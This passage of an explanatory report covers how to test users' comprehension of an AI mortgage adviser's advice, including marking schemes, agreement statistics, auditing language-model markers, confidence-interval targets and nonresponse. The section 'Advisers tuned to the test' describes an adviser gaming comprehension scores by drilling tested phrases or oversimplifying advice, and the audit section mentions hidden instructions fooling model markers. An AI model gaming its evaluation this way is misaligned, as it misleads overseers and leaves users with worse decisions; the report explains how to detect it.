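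Nagl also finds that experts agree best when they apply yes-or-no criteria. Markers can therefore answer three yes-or-no questions, and software can turn their replies into one of the four marks. Does the answer name a sale? Does it put the limit at 21 to 27 months? Does it state anything false that could cost more than £450? If the third reply is yes, the software marks the answer as dangerous. Otherwise, it gives full marks for a sale and a correct limit, partial marks for a sale alone, and "wrong" for anything else. Points that fail the disclosure check and answers that the marker can't interpret need their own codes.

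Some borrowers will give good answers that the guide doesn't cover. One might write, "If the fee for leaving turned out to be double." That is correct, since a charge of £7,200 would wipe out the gain, but a marker following the guide would mark it wrong. Nagl recommends correcting a faulty guide in a new version, recording the change, and re-marking every earlier answer it affects.

### Checking that markers agree

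Two people should mark the answers, or at least a sample of them, without seeing each other's marks. Markers who have seen a colleague's mark tend to move towards it.

Even expert markers can disagree widely. Nagl describes a German law exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each script using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale. Two biology education experts agreed much more closely in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026). They applied ten yes-or-no criteria to 130 answers by school pupils, and their agreement on each criterion, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.89 and 0.98. The pupils' answers were also far shorter than law scripts, so the criteria may explain only part of the difference.

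Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that two markers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two markers each mark 85 of 100 answers as right. They agree that 80 answers are right and 10 are wrong, so the observed agreement is 90%. If each had assigned the same number of "right" and "wrong" marks at random, both would on average have marked 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of answers as right and 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% as wrong. Chance agreement is therefore 74.5%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) = 0.61.

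The same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80 if each marker had judged half of the answers right, because chance agreement would then be only 50%. Kappa therefore falls when nearly everyone understands a point, even if the markers are just as careful. Testers should publish the counts as well as kappa.

When marks have an order, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With the four marks in the guide, a disagreement between full and partial would count as 1, between full and wrong as 4, and between full and dangerous as 9. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) explains that correlation is a poor substitute because it can be high even when markers rarely give the same mark. For example, two markers can have a perfect correlation when one always marks one level higher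 than the other.

Markers can settle their disagreements by discussion or ask a third person to decide. The kappa they report should come from before the discussion.

### Coding spoken explanations

Teach-back answers are harder to mark because people explain several things at once, in their own order. Markers can divide each explanation into segments and label what each one contains.

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, used this method to evaluate PISTA, an AI agent that edits spreadsheets one step at a time and explains each step. Sixteen people completed one task with PISTA and another with an ordinary agent. After each task, they explained aloud what the agent had done and why. The researchers coded the explanations for five kinds of content:

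| Code | What the person mentions | Equivalent for the mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| PROC | A step the agent took, or its outcome | "It compared my deal with a new one" |
| MECH | How or why a change happened | "The payment drops because the rate is lower" |
| FORM | A formula or piece of logic | "You divide the fee by the monthly saving" |
| ERR | Where the agent went wrong | "It ignored the parental leave" |
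| SPEC | A particular column, cell or value | "£3,600" |

Raters settled disagreements by discussion, and the score was the number of coded segments. Explanations averaged 4.38 segments with PISTA and 2.94 with the ordinary agent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015). The paper's kappa of 0.91 comes from an earlier study with eight participants and a different codebook, so it doesn't show how reliable these scores are.

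The scheme records what kind of explanation someone gives, which a list of right and wrong points would miss. But the score measures how much relevant material people mention, not directly how much they get right. This favours talkative people, and may also favour people who can repeat formulas they have just read in PISTA's explanations. A borrower could collect several codes by explaining the monthly saving in detail without mentioning the exit charge. For an AI adviser, it would make more sense to mark each segment against the answer key first, then use the codes to describe how people reason about the points they get right or wrong.

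### Language models as markers

If an AI adviser has thousands of users, they may give too many answers for people to mark. Language models can mark answers well when the right answers are short and clear. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and two people marked 400 short answers against reference answers. Kappa was at least 0.93 for every pair of markers, so the model's marks matched each person's about as closely as the two people's marks matched each other.

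Models can also mark longer work. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with pairs of human markers on a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. The best model's marks differed from the average of the two human marks by 1.64 out of 35, while the humans' marks differed from each other by 2.61. This comparison favours the model because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their errors, but the model still did better in a fairer comparison with a single human marker.

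Partly right answers are harder for language models to mark. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues had GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 (all since superseded) apply the ten biology criteria to 152 answers to each of two questions. When an expert had judged an answer fully right, GPT-5.2's marks differed from the expert's on fewer than 0.1 of the ten criteria on average. When the expert had found four to seven criteria met, they differed on an average of 2.2 to 3.0. A second human expert's marks differed from the first's on an average of no more than 0.5 for the same partly right answers. A comprehension test will produce many such answers, from borrowers who know there is a fee but not how large it is.

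Deng, Farber and Tang (2026) found in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* that an older open model, Qwen 2.5-72B, agreed well with experts on whether answers were right or wrong, but less well as the marking scale became finer. This is another reason to build the four marks from yes-or-no questions.

A question that people find easy to mark may still be hard for a model. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) analysed 890 results from studies of short-answer marking and found no reliable link between how hard a question was for people to mark and how hard it was for models. Models also agreed less with human markers on questions that depended more on interpreting meaning. Most of the evidence comes from older models marking children's writing, so it may overstate how hard it is for current models to mark adults' answers.

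### Where models are lenient

Several studies have found that models give credit to answers that don't deserve it. The biology results test this directly, because when the expert found none of the ten criteria in an answer, the model could disagree only by being too generous. GPT-5.2 credited such answers with an average of 1.1 criteria on one question and 0.7 on the other. Claude Opus 4.5 credited them with 0.8 and 5.6, so a model that does well on one question can fail badly on a similar one.

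*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites research finding that a model is more likely to mark leniently when it has no reference answer. Habibullah and colleagues saw the same pattern with one of the cheaper Gemini models, which gave 1.78 marks too few on average with the reference solution and 3.30 too many without it.

A good marking guide may not be enough to prevent this. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the AI had three files of marking criteria but still gave handwritten university exams 0.68 marks more than a human did. The bias reappeared when it re-marked them a week later. A difference that small matters mainly to students near a grade boundary, and in a comprehension test it would matter most when the result is close to the target.

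Models can also mark too strictly. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), human markers gave AI-written essay answers to a professional finance exam 5.6 points more on average than a model did. Developers therefore have to test whether a model is too strict or too lenient on their own questions.

Telling a lenient model to be strict is risky. Habibullah and colleagues added a short "harsh" instruction to the prompt, including a ban on partial credit for code that didn't run correctly. It made 14 of 17 open models mark far too severely, and three of them gave almost everyone zero. Leading closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, became harsher but still marked sensibly. On a second exam, the same instruction improved seven of the open models because they had been too generous before.

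### Auditing a model that marks answers

The adviser's own model should not be the only marker, because it may accept answers that repeat its own mistakes. Nagl cites research in which models marking without a reference answer agreed with experts only on questions that the models could answer themselves. If the adviser's model wrongly tells borrowers that the new mortgage has no lock-in, it may then give them full marks for repeating the error.

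The study of 400 short answers is some evidence against this worry, because it found no sign that Gemini 2.5 Flash marked its own answers more leniently than GPT-4o's. But Gemini had reference answers to check them against, as a model marker would if it had an answer key based on the lender's documents.

Using several models is a limited safeguard, because averaging their marks can't remove an error they all make. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) found that models marking programming work agreed closely with each other but not with teachers. The teachers may have made some of the mistakes, but the models' agreement with each other doesn't show which marks were right.

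An audit can begin with invented answers whose correct marks are known. A blank answer should earn nothing, and a clumsy paraphrase of a right answer should earn full marks. "Two months" should count as dangerous, as should an answer that states the right rule and then rejects it, such as "They say you lose out if you sell within two years, but that's rubbish." Nagl also recommends testing for instructions hidden in answers, which fooled rubric-based markers in 56.9% of attempts in one study. Ordinary borrowers have little reason to hide instructions unless testers pay them for good scores.

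The model should also quote the words that earned each mark, so that software can check that they appear in the answer. A person still has to judge whether those words justify the mark.

Next, people mark a random sample of answers without seeing the model's marks. Comparing the two sets of marks gives the model's sensitivity (the share of right answers it marks right) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it marks wrong). Suppose 75% of borrowers really know a point, and the model has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 70%. The model will mark 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 81% of answers right, which would appear to meet a target of 80%.

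Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an established correction:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.51 ÷ 0.68 = 75%

The correction adds uncertainty because the two error rates are estimates. If the model marked answers from 400 borrowers, and people marked 150 answers right and 50 wrong to estimate the error rates, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 66% to 82%. In this example, marking more wrong answers by hand would narrow the interval most efficiently, since specificity is the less certain of the two rates.

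The same correction may not suit every group. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of error rates to compare two groups of answers can reverse the result. In a test with biology questions, the formula's denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.09 for one AI's answers and 0.38 for another's, although the same model had marked both. Developers comparing two versions of an adviser should therefore check the marker's error rates separately on answers from users of each version.

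They also need to repeat the audit when the marking model changes. Nagl cites a study in which updates changed how severely a model marked by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Between audits, people can mark the answers that the model labels partial or dangerous, and a random sample of the rest to catch confident mistakes.

### Why an average hides failure

Suppose a test covers four points: the saving, the exit charge, the effect of an early sale, and the fact that the adviser didn't know the borrower's plans. If 85% of borrowers know each point, the average score is 85%. But if knowing one point doesn't change the chance of knowing another, only 52% of borrowers (0.85⁴) know all four.

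In practice, people who know one point are probably more likely to know the others. The share who know all four could be as high as 85%, if the same people miss all four, or as low as 40%, if nobody misses more than one. The average score is the same in every case, so testers have to count the people who know all four.

An average score can also let good answers make up for a dangerous one. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a model used an official committee's marking criteria to grade three AI-written legal judgments. The model gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. A borrower who understands almost everything about a mortgage but wrongly thinks the exit charge is £300 could still lose thousands of pounds. Testers should therefore report separately how many people gave at least one dangerous answer.

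Partial marks cause a similar problem. If they count as half, a group in which everyone is partly right scores the same as one in which half the people are fully right and half know nothing. It is simpler to count only full marks towards the target and use partial marks to find out what needs explaining better.

### The FDA's confidence-interval rule

Under the FDA's rule, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval must exceed a target set in advance. The interval is a range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with the results, so the rule guards against passing because of a lucky sample.

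With a target of 80%, 170 right answers out of 200 is not enough. The observed rate is 85%, but the lower limit is 79.4% by the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate intervals for percentages. With 340 out of 400, the observed rate is still 85%, but the lower limit is 81.2%, so the study passes. The lowest passing scores are 172 out of 200 and 336 out of 400.

A small study can easily fail even if the advice is good enough. If 85% of users understand a point, a study of 200 users has just under a 40% chance of showing that the rate is above 80%, and a study of 400 has just under a 75% chance. The FDA suggests planning for an 80% to 90% chance, which would take roughly 470 to 620 users. If 90% of users understand the point, 110 to 140 are enough for the same chance. Improving the advice before the main study may therefore be cheaper than recruiting more people.

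A study with several primary points should normally have to pass on all of them. Testers then don't need to adjust the intervals for the number of points, because adding points can only make the study harder to pass. But a study with an 80% chance of passing on each of four unrelated points has only a 41% chance of passing on all four. It would need about a 95% chance on each to bring the overall chance above 80%.

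Even if the results meet the pass mark on each of the four points, most people may not know all four. If that matters, testers can make the share of people who know all four a primary result with its own target.

### Choosing the target

The FDA says the target should reflect the clinical significance of each point, but gives no figure. For financial advice, developers can start by estimating the harm a given target would allow.

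Suppose 10,000 borrowers switch and 5% of them sell within 24 months, with sales spread evenly over the period and an average loss of £1,800. If 20% of borrowers don't know that an early sale loses money, and they are as likely as anyone else to sell, about 100 people will lose a total of £180,000 without having known the risk. If only 10% don't know, the figures fall to 50 people and £90,000. Whoever sets the pass mark can then judge whether sparing 50 people a total loss of £90,000 justifies the cost of better advice. A misunderstanding that could kill someone would call for a much higher target, or for a safeguard that doesn't depend on understanding.

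The FCA's 2026 review describes a firm that tested its product communications with customers in vulnerable circumstances and redrafted them until those customers correctly recalled at least 80% of the key points. The firm set the 80% target itself, and the figure is best seen as a convention. The FCA presents the testing as good practice but does not require that figure or connect it to the harm a mistake would cause. Customers could also average 80% recall while all missing the same important point.

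A firm that keeps redrafting until a test succeeds may also pass by chance. Suppose 75% of customers know a point, and the firm tests each draft on 50 new people, stopping when at least 40 get it right. Even if the redrafting achieves nothing, each round has a 26% chance of success, and three rounds have a 60% chance of at least one success. The firm can avoid this by using small samples to improve the draft, then testing the final version once on a larger group of new people under the FDA's rule.

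### Results for people with low literacy

A good overall result can hide poor understanding among people who read less well. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to include enough people with low literacy to analyse separately, and to report their results alongside everyone else's. It recommends measuring literacy with a validated test, because education is not a reliable substitute. For labels that require people to work with numbers, it suggests a test that also covers numeracy. Testing numeracy matters for mortgages, since the FCA reports that 34% of UK adults have poor or low financial numeracy.

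*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two open models gave essays lower marks for informal language and non-native phrasing. A model with the same bias could make users who write less fluently seem to understand less than they do. If a model does the marking, people should check more of these users' answers by hand.

The following invented results are for 400 borrowers, 80 of whom have low literacy. The adviser had stated all four points. The target is higher for the exit charge and the early sale because mistakes about them cost more.

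| Result | Target | All 400 borrowers (95% interval) | Target met? | The 80 with low literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the monthly saving | 80% | 92% (89% to 94%) | Yes | 85% |
| Knows the exit charge | 90% | 94% (91% to 96%) | Yes | 90% |
| Knows that selling within 24 months loses money | 90% | 85% (81% to 88%) | No | 65% |
| Knows that the adviser was unaware of any plans to sell | 80% | 83% (79% to 86%) | No | 70% |
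| Knows all four points | None | 66% (61% to 70%) | – | 40% |
| Gave at least one dangerous answer | None | 11% (8% to 14%) | – | 20% |

The average across the four points is 88.5%, but the advice fails on two of them. For the borrower's plans, the observed rate is above the target, and the advice might pass in a larger study. For the early sale, the whole interval is below the target, so the explanation needs to change. It works worst for people with low literacy, whose interval on that point runs from 54% to 75%. Before redrafting it, the developers should read the dangerous answers that 16 people in that group gave. If most of the 16 wrote "two months", the explanation of the exit charge may be the cause, even though 90% of the group could state the amount.

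## How the test itself can distort the result

A score can reflect the test more than the advice, and even careful marking can't correct that. If 85% of borrowers know that selling within 24 months loses money, some may have learned it from an earlier question, and others may have known it before they used the AI adviser. The borrowers who agreed to take the test may also understand more than those who ignored the invitation.

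### Questions that change the user

A borrower asked what it would cost to leave the old deal may go back and look, notice the £3,600 for the first time, and decide not to switch. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites an experiment in which asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the exercise they reported two months later by 12%.

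The average effect is probably much smaller. In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) pooled 116 published tests and found an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of people would have acted anyway, an effect that size would raise the share to roughly 60%. In *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) pooled 43 randomised trials with more than 104,000 people and found an effect of 0.06, which would raise the share to only about 53%. Even that may be too high, because they found signs that studies with no effect had gone unpublished. In the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, the pooled effect was −0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

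Those trials mostly asked people about their attitudes, intentions and habits. A comprehension test could have a larger effect because its questions contain facts about the decision, especially if testers correct wrong answers. Doctors have used such a test to teach patients. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) describes a trial in which patients awaiting spinal surgery answered 27 true-or-false questions, received corrections and then discussed the subject with a nurse by phone. They knew more than a control group both when they entered hospital and six months after the operation.

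Research on teach-back is less consistent. The review *Teach-back* reports that 95% of studies found it effective, but most measured learning immediately afterwards. In the Dutch emergency department, Mahajan and colleagues found that 49% of patients with an ordinary discharge misunderstood or forgot something on at least one topic, compared with 12% of those who had teach-back. A few days later the figures were 53% and 34%, so the gap had narrowed from 37 percentage points to 19.

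Randomised trials have found smaller or less certain benefits. In a surgical trial that Seely and colleagues describe, software prompted clinicians to question patients before they signed a consent form and to explain again where necessary. These patients scored 71.4% on a comprehension test, compared with 68.2% for patients who got the same explanation without the questioning.

Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, reviewed nine randomised trials. The clearest benefit was in giving children the right dose of medicine, but the parents in those trials had also received aids such as pictograms and dosing syringes. In the most direct test of teach-back alone, 85 carers learned from pictures how much toothpaste to give a child, and adding teach-back made no significant difference to the amount they used. Şenol and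 colleagues also cite a 2026 meta-analysis of adult patients and their carers that found no consistent effect on knowledge.

Some apparent learning comes from the way researchers retest people. Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, warn that many trials of quizzes with feedback retest only the people who failed the first test. Suppose 100 borrowers know nothing about the exit charge and guess among four options. About 25 will be right. If the other 75 guess again and avoid their first answer, about 25 more will be right, so the share who pass doubles although nobody has learned anything.

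Developers can find out whether a test changes what users do by choosing at random whom to test, then comparing the two groups. If 50% of untested borrowers switch and 44% of tested ones do, and the difference is too large to be chance, the test has changed some decisions. The tested group must include everyone who was invited, even those who ignored the invitation. Otherwise, developers will be comparing keen borrowers with ordinary ones.

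A test can distort the result even when everyone takes the same one. French, Miles and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* that a measurement can give a control group part of the treatment. Suppose a new version of the adviser explains the exit charge better than the old one. If users of both versions then take a test that mentions the charge, users of the old version will learn about it too, and the new version will seem to have less effect on decisions than it does. Developers should therefore measure how a new version affects what people do by looking at users they haven't tested.

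### What users already knew

If 78% of borrowers answer a question correctly after reading the advice, and 60% of similar borrowers do so without seeing it, the advice has raised the share of correct answers by 18 percentage points. That is 45% of the 40 points it could have added. With 200 borrowers in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 18 points runs from about 9 to 27.

The gain is a net figure. The advice may have taught 25% of borrowers the answer and confused another 7% who would otherwise have been right. Checking which wrong answers became more common after the advice can help find this second group.

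Borrowers will already know some points better than others. Hardly anyone could guess that leaving this deal costs £3,600, but many know that early exit charges exist. A high score with almost no gain suggests that the question tests common knowledge. The point may still belong in the answer key, because the borrower needs to know it wherever they learned it, but the adviser shouldn't get credit for it.

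Developers also have to decide what the comparison group should see instead of the advice. Nishimura and colleagues describe a small experiment in which a computer character talked people through a consent form. The character did about as well as a human doing the same task, and among people with adequate health literacy, both did better than reading the form alone. The character therefore looks useful or unremarkable depending on the comparison. For the mortgage adviser, a group who read only the lender's offer would show what the adviser adds to paperwork borrowers would receive anyway.

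Testing the same borrowers before and after the advice can distort the result, because they learn from the first test what to look for. French and colleagues mention a design that can detect this, the Solomon four-group design, in which researchers randomly decide both who gets the intervention and who takes a test beforehand. Suppose that 78% of borrowers who see the advice without a first test answer correctly afterward, compared with 86% of those who took one. If a first test makes no difference to borrowers who never see the advice, the extra eight points probably come from reading the advice with the questions in mind. Because the design needs four groups, French and colleagues recommend it only when there are several reasons to expect a problem.

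### Memory and understanding

A test from memory would favour a borrower who remembers the phrase "24 months" but doesn't realise that selling after 18 would lose money. An open-page test, in which people can look at the advice as they answer, would favour a borrower who forgets the figure but can quickly work out the loss once they see it.

Nishimura and colleagues found that a few consent studies let people look at the information during the test, while most tested them from memory. The delay before testing also varies widely, so the same score can mean very different things in different studies. Faisal and colleagues counted knowledge as "immediate" if researchers tested it within a week. Their review includes a Nigerian study of people who had consented within the previous hour, a Spanish one that allowed up to 30 days, and a Canadian one that questioned patients 4 to 52 weeks after treatment.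 In a survey by O'Sullivan, Feeney and colleagues (2021), *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 54% of participants had signed their consent form more than a year earlier. They only rated their own understanding, but after so long even a test would have measured memory to a large extent.

The delay between an explanation and the test can change which explanation looks better. In two trials that Nishimura and colleagues reviewed, researchers added a video to the usual consent materials. On the day, injecting drug users scored 80% with the video and 81% without it, and pregnant women scored 95% with it and 91% without it. Neither difference was significant, but in both trials people who had seen the video remembered more later. A developer who tested only on the day would have dropped the video. Same-day testing would also have led a developer to expect too much of teach-back,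 in which people explain the information back in their own words.

To separate memory from understanding, testers can randomly let half of the borrowers see the advice while they answer. These are invented results:

| Question | Advice on screen | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| "What does it cost to leave the old deal?" | 92% right | 60% right |
| "Sam switches and sells after 18 months. Is Sam better off? Why?" | 61% right | 57% right |

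Most borrowers can find the exit charge when they need it, so the low score from memory may not matter much. Even when borrowers can see the advice, it barely helps them with Sam's case, so the explanation needs improvement. But when the advice is visible during a test, people can copy a sentence from it without understanding it. Answers that repeat the adviser's exact words suggest this, and asking about a scenario that doesn't appear in the advice is a good way to prevent it.

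How testers ask about a loan term should depend on when the borrower will need to know it. Borrowers can check the exit charge on the day they sign, but lapse conditions matter later, so testers should ask about those from memory and after a delay.

### Reading, language and effort

People who read less well may score low because the advice is too hard to understand or because the test questions are. Researchers can't tell which from the scores alone, so they could mistake a fault in the test for a problem with the AI's advice.

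Reading skill is also hard to separate from effort. *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials* describes studies in which people who read a consent form carefully understood it better, but careful readers also tended to be more educated. Mahajan and colleagues found that education affected their patients' scores. They excluded anyone who did not speak enough Dutch, which made the interviews possible but left out some of the people most likely to misunderstand a discharge.

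Testers can give all borrowers the same written advice, then randomly assign them to read or hear the questions. If those who hear the questions score higher, the written test was partly measuring reading ability. Borrowers should also be able to answer in the language they know best, even if the advice was in English. Otherwise, someone who understood the advice may lack the words to explain it.

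Another check is to include a short notice on an easy, unrelated subject, such as a library's late fees, with questions in the same format. A mortgage borrower who gets these questions wrong is probably struggling with the test or not trying. If they miss only the questions about the mortgage advice, they more likely have trouble with the advice itself.

People who aren't trying tend to answer in a few seconds, choose the same option every time or write "don't know" throughout. But a confused borrower may do the same, so excluding such people after seeing the results could remove the failures the test is meant to find. It is safer to set the exclusion rule beforehand, base it on something unrelated to the mortgage, and publish the score with and without the people it excludes. Paying for right answers would increase effort, but perhaps to a level that borrowers never reach at home. The score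 would then measure what people can understand when they try, which may be well above what they usually understand.

### People who do not answer

Suppose an AI adviser's developers invite 1,000 users to take a test, and 300 answer, of whom 240 pass. The pass rate among those who answered is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 75% to 84%. This interval allows only for chance, not for how the other 700 would have done. The share of all 1,000 users who would pass could be anywhere from 24% (240 ÷ 1,000), if none of those 700 would, to 94% (940 ÷ 1,000), if all of them would.

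The general formula is short. If a share *r* of the invited users answer, and a share *p* of those pass:

lowest possible share = *r* × *p*

highest possible share = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*)

The width of the range is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the response rate, so here it is 70 percentage points. Inviting more users at the same response rate wouldn't narrow the range, but raising the rate to 80% would narrow it to 20 points.

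O'Sullivan and colleagues handed out 200 paper questionnaires and got 47 back, so a range calculated from those forms would be more than 76 percentage points wide. Most of their 169 responses came from an online version that people passed on to each other. Nobody knows how many people saw that version, so no range can be calculated for it.

When testers compare two groups, the ranges can show whether missing people could account for the difference. This table applies the formula to the Dutch study and to a trial in the review by Şenol and colleagues, in which parents learned the safe dose of a common painkiller for their child:

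| Study and result | Group | People reached | Result among them | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahajan and colleagues: fell short on at least one topic after 2–4 days | Ordinary discharge | 194 of 239 | 53% | 43% to 62% |
| | Teach-back | 217 of 244 | 34% | 30% to 41% |
| Painkiller trial: knew a safe dose after 2–3 days | Standard care | 62 of 83 | 45% | 34% to 59% |
| | Teach-back and other help | 35 of 66 | 71% | 38% to 85% |

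In the Dutch study the two ranges don't overlap, so the missing patients can't explain the whole difference, whatever they would have said, though the groups were not randomised. In the painkiller trial the ranges overlap a great deal. The observed advantage of 26 points is larger than in the Dutch study, but the trial lost nearly half of the parents in the teach-back group, and the advantage could disappear if most of those parents had forgotten the dose.

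These are worst cases, and the truth is usually somewhere inside the range. Developers can narrow it by trying hard to reach a few of the people who didn't answer. Suppose they pick 100 of the 700 at random and phone them repeatedly until 80 have taken the test, and 40 of them pass. Between 40% and 60% of those 100 would have passed, depending on the 20 they never reached. If the same is true of all 700, the share for all 1,000 users is between 52% and 66%, before allowing for chance. This range is much narrower than 24% to 94%, and all of it is below the volunteers' 80%.

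Adjusting the results for age, loan size or time spent reading can also help, but only if people who take the test and people who skip it are otherwise alike. They aren't if borrowers skip it because they found the advice confusing.

### Advisers tuned to the test

If developers reward an AI adviser for users' comprehension scores, it may learn to coach users for the test, just as an adviser rewarded for approval may learn to please them. For example, if the test always asks how soon a sale would lose money, the adviser could end every conversation with "Remember: selling within 24 months loses money." It is good to say this clearly, but borrowers might learn to repeat the sentence without being able to use it, and the reminder might crowd out warnings that the test doesn't cover.

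Simplifying the advice can cause more harm. "Keep your current deal" is easy to understand because it involves no exit charge, new lock-in or deadline. An adviser that said this to everyone would score very well on a comprehension test, but every borrower who stayed in their home for four years would miss out on £3,600.

The invented results below show how developers could recognise these problems. The familiar questions have been in use since the first version. Someone outside the development team wrote the unseen scenarios after the developers had finished each version. The last column shows how often the adviser recommended the option that was better given everything the borrower could have told it.

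| Version of the adviser | Familiar questions | Unseen scenarios | Right recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 66% | 90% |
| Repeats the tested phrases | 92% | 67% | 90% |
| Tells everyone to keep their deal | 96% | 95% | 45% |
| Explains the break-even point better | 86% | 83% | 91% |

The second version has improved only on the questions its developers knew about. Rotating the questions makes this harder. Testers can write a dozen versions of each question, with different names, sums and dates, and give each borrower one at random. The versions won't be equally difficult, so testers should try them all on the same group first and keep a few unchanged to compare scores over time. Rotation does little to stop an adviser from dropping points the test doesn't cover, so testers should sometimes ask about the rest of the answer key too.

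Neither rotation nor unseen scenarios would catch the third version, because its users do understand its advice. Catching it requires a separate check of the advice's quality, and the reviewers should work from the facts of each case without seeing the comprehension scores. Developers should also set a separate minimum for each measure. If they averaged the two, the third version would score 70%, not far below the original's 78%, although it recommends the better option only half as often.

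### Testing a live product

Suppose 10,000 borrowers a month use the mortgage adviser. Before any of them see its advice, software assigns them at random to four groups:

| Group | Borrowers a month | When they take the test |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 300 | After reading the lender's offer but before the advice |
| Immediate | 300 | Straight after the advice, which stays on the screen |
| Delayed | 300 | From memory, half of them on day 7 and half on day 20 |
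| Untested | 9,100 | Never |

The baseline group receives the advice a few minutes later, so nobody goes without it. The test has five questions. Four cover the saving, the exit charge, an early sale and what the adviser didn't know, each in a randomly chosen version. The fifth covers a point drawn from the rest of the answer key. Everyone answers questions on the same four points, so developers can still count how many people know all four.

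If half of the invited borrowers respond and each takes four minutes, the test uses 30 hours of borrowers' time a month. That averages about 11 seconds for each person who uses the adviser, and 91% of users never see a question. Inviting everyone would take more than 330 hours. Developers can also promise not to invite the same person twice in a year.

After four months, each tested group would have about 600 answers, enough for a reasonable chance of showing that a true rate of 85% is above 80%. But with half of the borrowers not responding, the possible range would still be 50 points wide. An interviewer should therefore phone about 30 randomly chosen nonrespondents each month.

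By then developers could also compare the actions of 3,600 invited borrowers with those of 36,400 untested ones. If about half of the borrowers switch, the comparison would probably detect a difference of 2.5 percentage points, slightly less than the average question-behaviour effect that Miles and colleagues found. After a single month, it would reliably detect only differences of about five points or more. Developers should publish the action rate from the untested group.

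Borrowers who give a dangerous answer should see the correct one as soon as they finish, so the comparison of actions measures the effect of the questions and the corrections together. Leaving out the corrections would isolate the effect of the questions, but some borrowers would then sign a mortgage while the developers knew that they had misunderstood it.

Some people may resent being tested. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* reports that teach-back improved comprehension in seven studies but lowered satisfaction, and that patients in one study found it "condescending". However, Seely and colleagues describe a study in which surgical patients were highly satisfied with teach-back. They recommend that clinicians start by saying they want to check how well they explained things, which puts the responsibility on the clinician. The invitation to borrowers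 could do the same: "We're checking whether our adviser explains things clearly. Would you answer five questions? It takes about four minutes, and you can skip it."

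## Whether better understanding leads to better decisions

Even a flawless comprehension test would not show whether users who understand a recommendation make better decisions about it. The FDA warns that label comprehension doesn't predict behaviour, but it still recommends checking that people understand a drug's label before studying how they use the drug. A confusing label is unlikely to work, but people may also ignore a label they understand.

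### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared a test of understanding with real decisions. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

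In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide about meals. In a second experiment, other people judged the meals, and 65 of them saw both the AI's recommendation and its explanation.

| Result | Pictures of similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's decision correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Judged the meal correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judged the meal correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
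| Preferred this explanation after predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred this explanation after making decisions | 37% | 63% |

The prediction test results did not suggest that people would catch more of the AI's errors with the pictures. Choosing the explanation people preferred after making real decisions would have meant choosing the worse one. Performance differed only when the AI was wrong, which supports the advice in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) to measure how well people recover from an AI's errors.

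Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because people have to study an explanation to predict the AI, but can ignore it when making a decision. In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud. Like the people who had predicted the AI, eight of them preferred the pictures, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention.

The experiments compare group averages, so they don't show whether an individual who predicts an AI well also decides well with its help. Predicting an AI is also different from understanding its advice. But comprehension tests have the same weakness as prediction tests, because both make people pay attention to information they might otherwise skip.

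Baer and colleagues accept that results from prediction tests may not carry over to decisions, but call the ability to predict an AI "a minimal requirement". They argue that an explanation is unlikely to improve decisions in practice if it doesn't help people predict the AI even in a controlled experiment. This is plausible for explanations, but a recommendation can improve decisions even if people ignore the explanation.

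### Better decisions without learning

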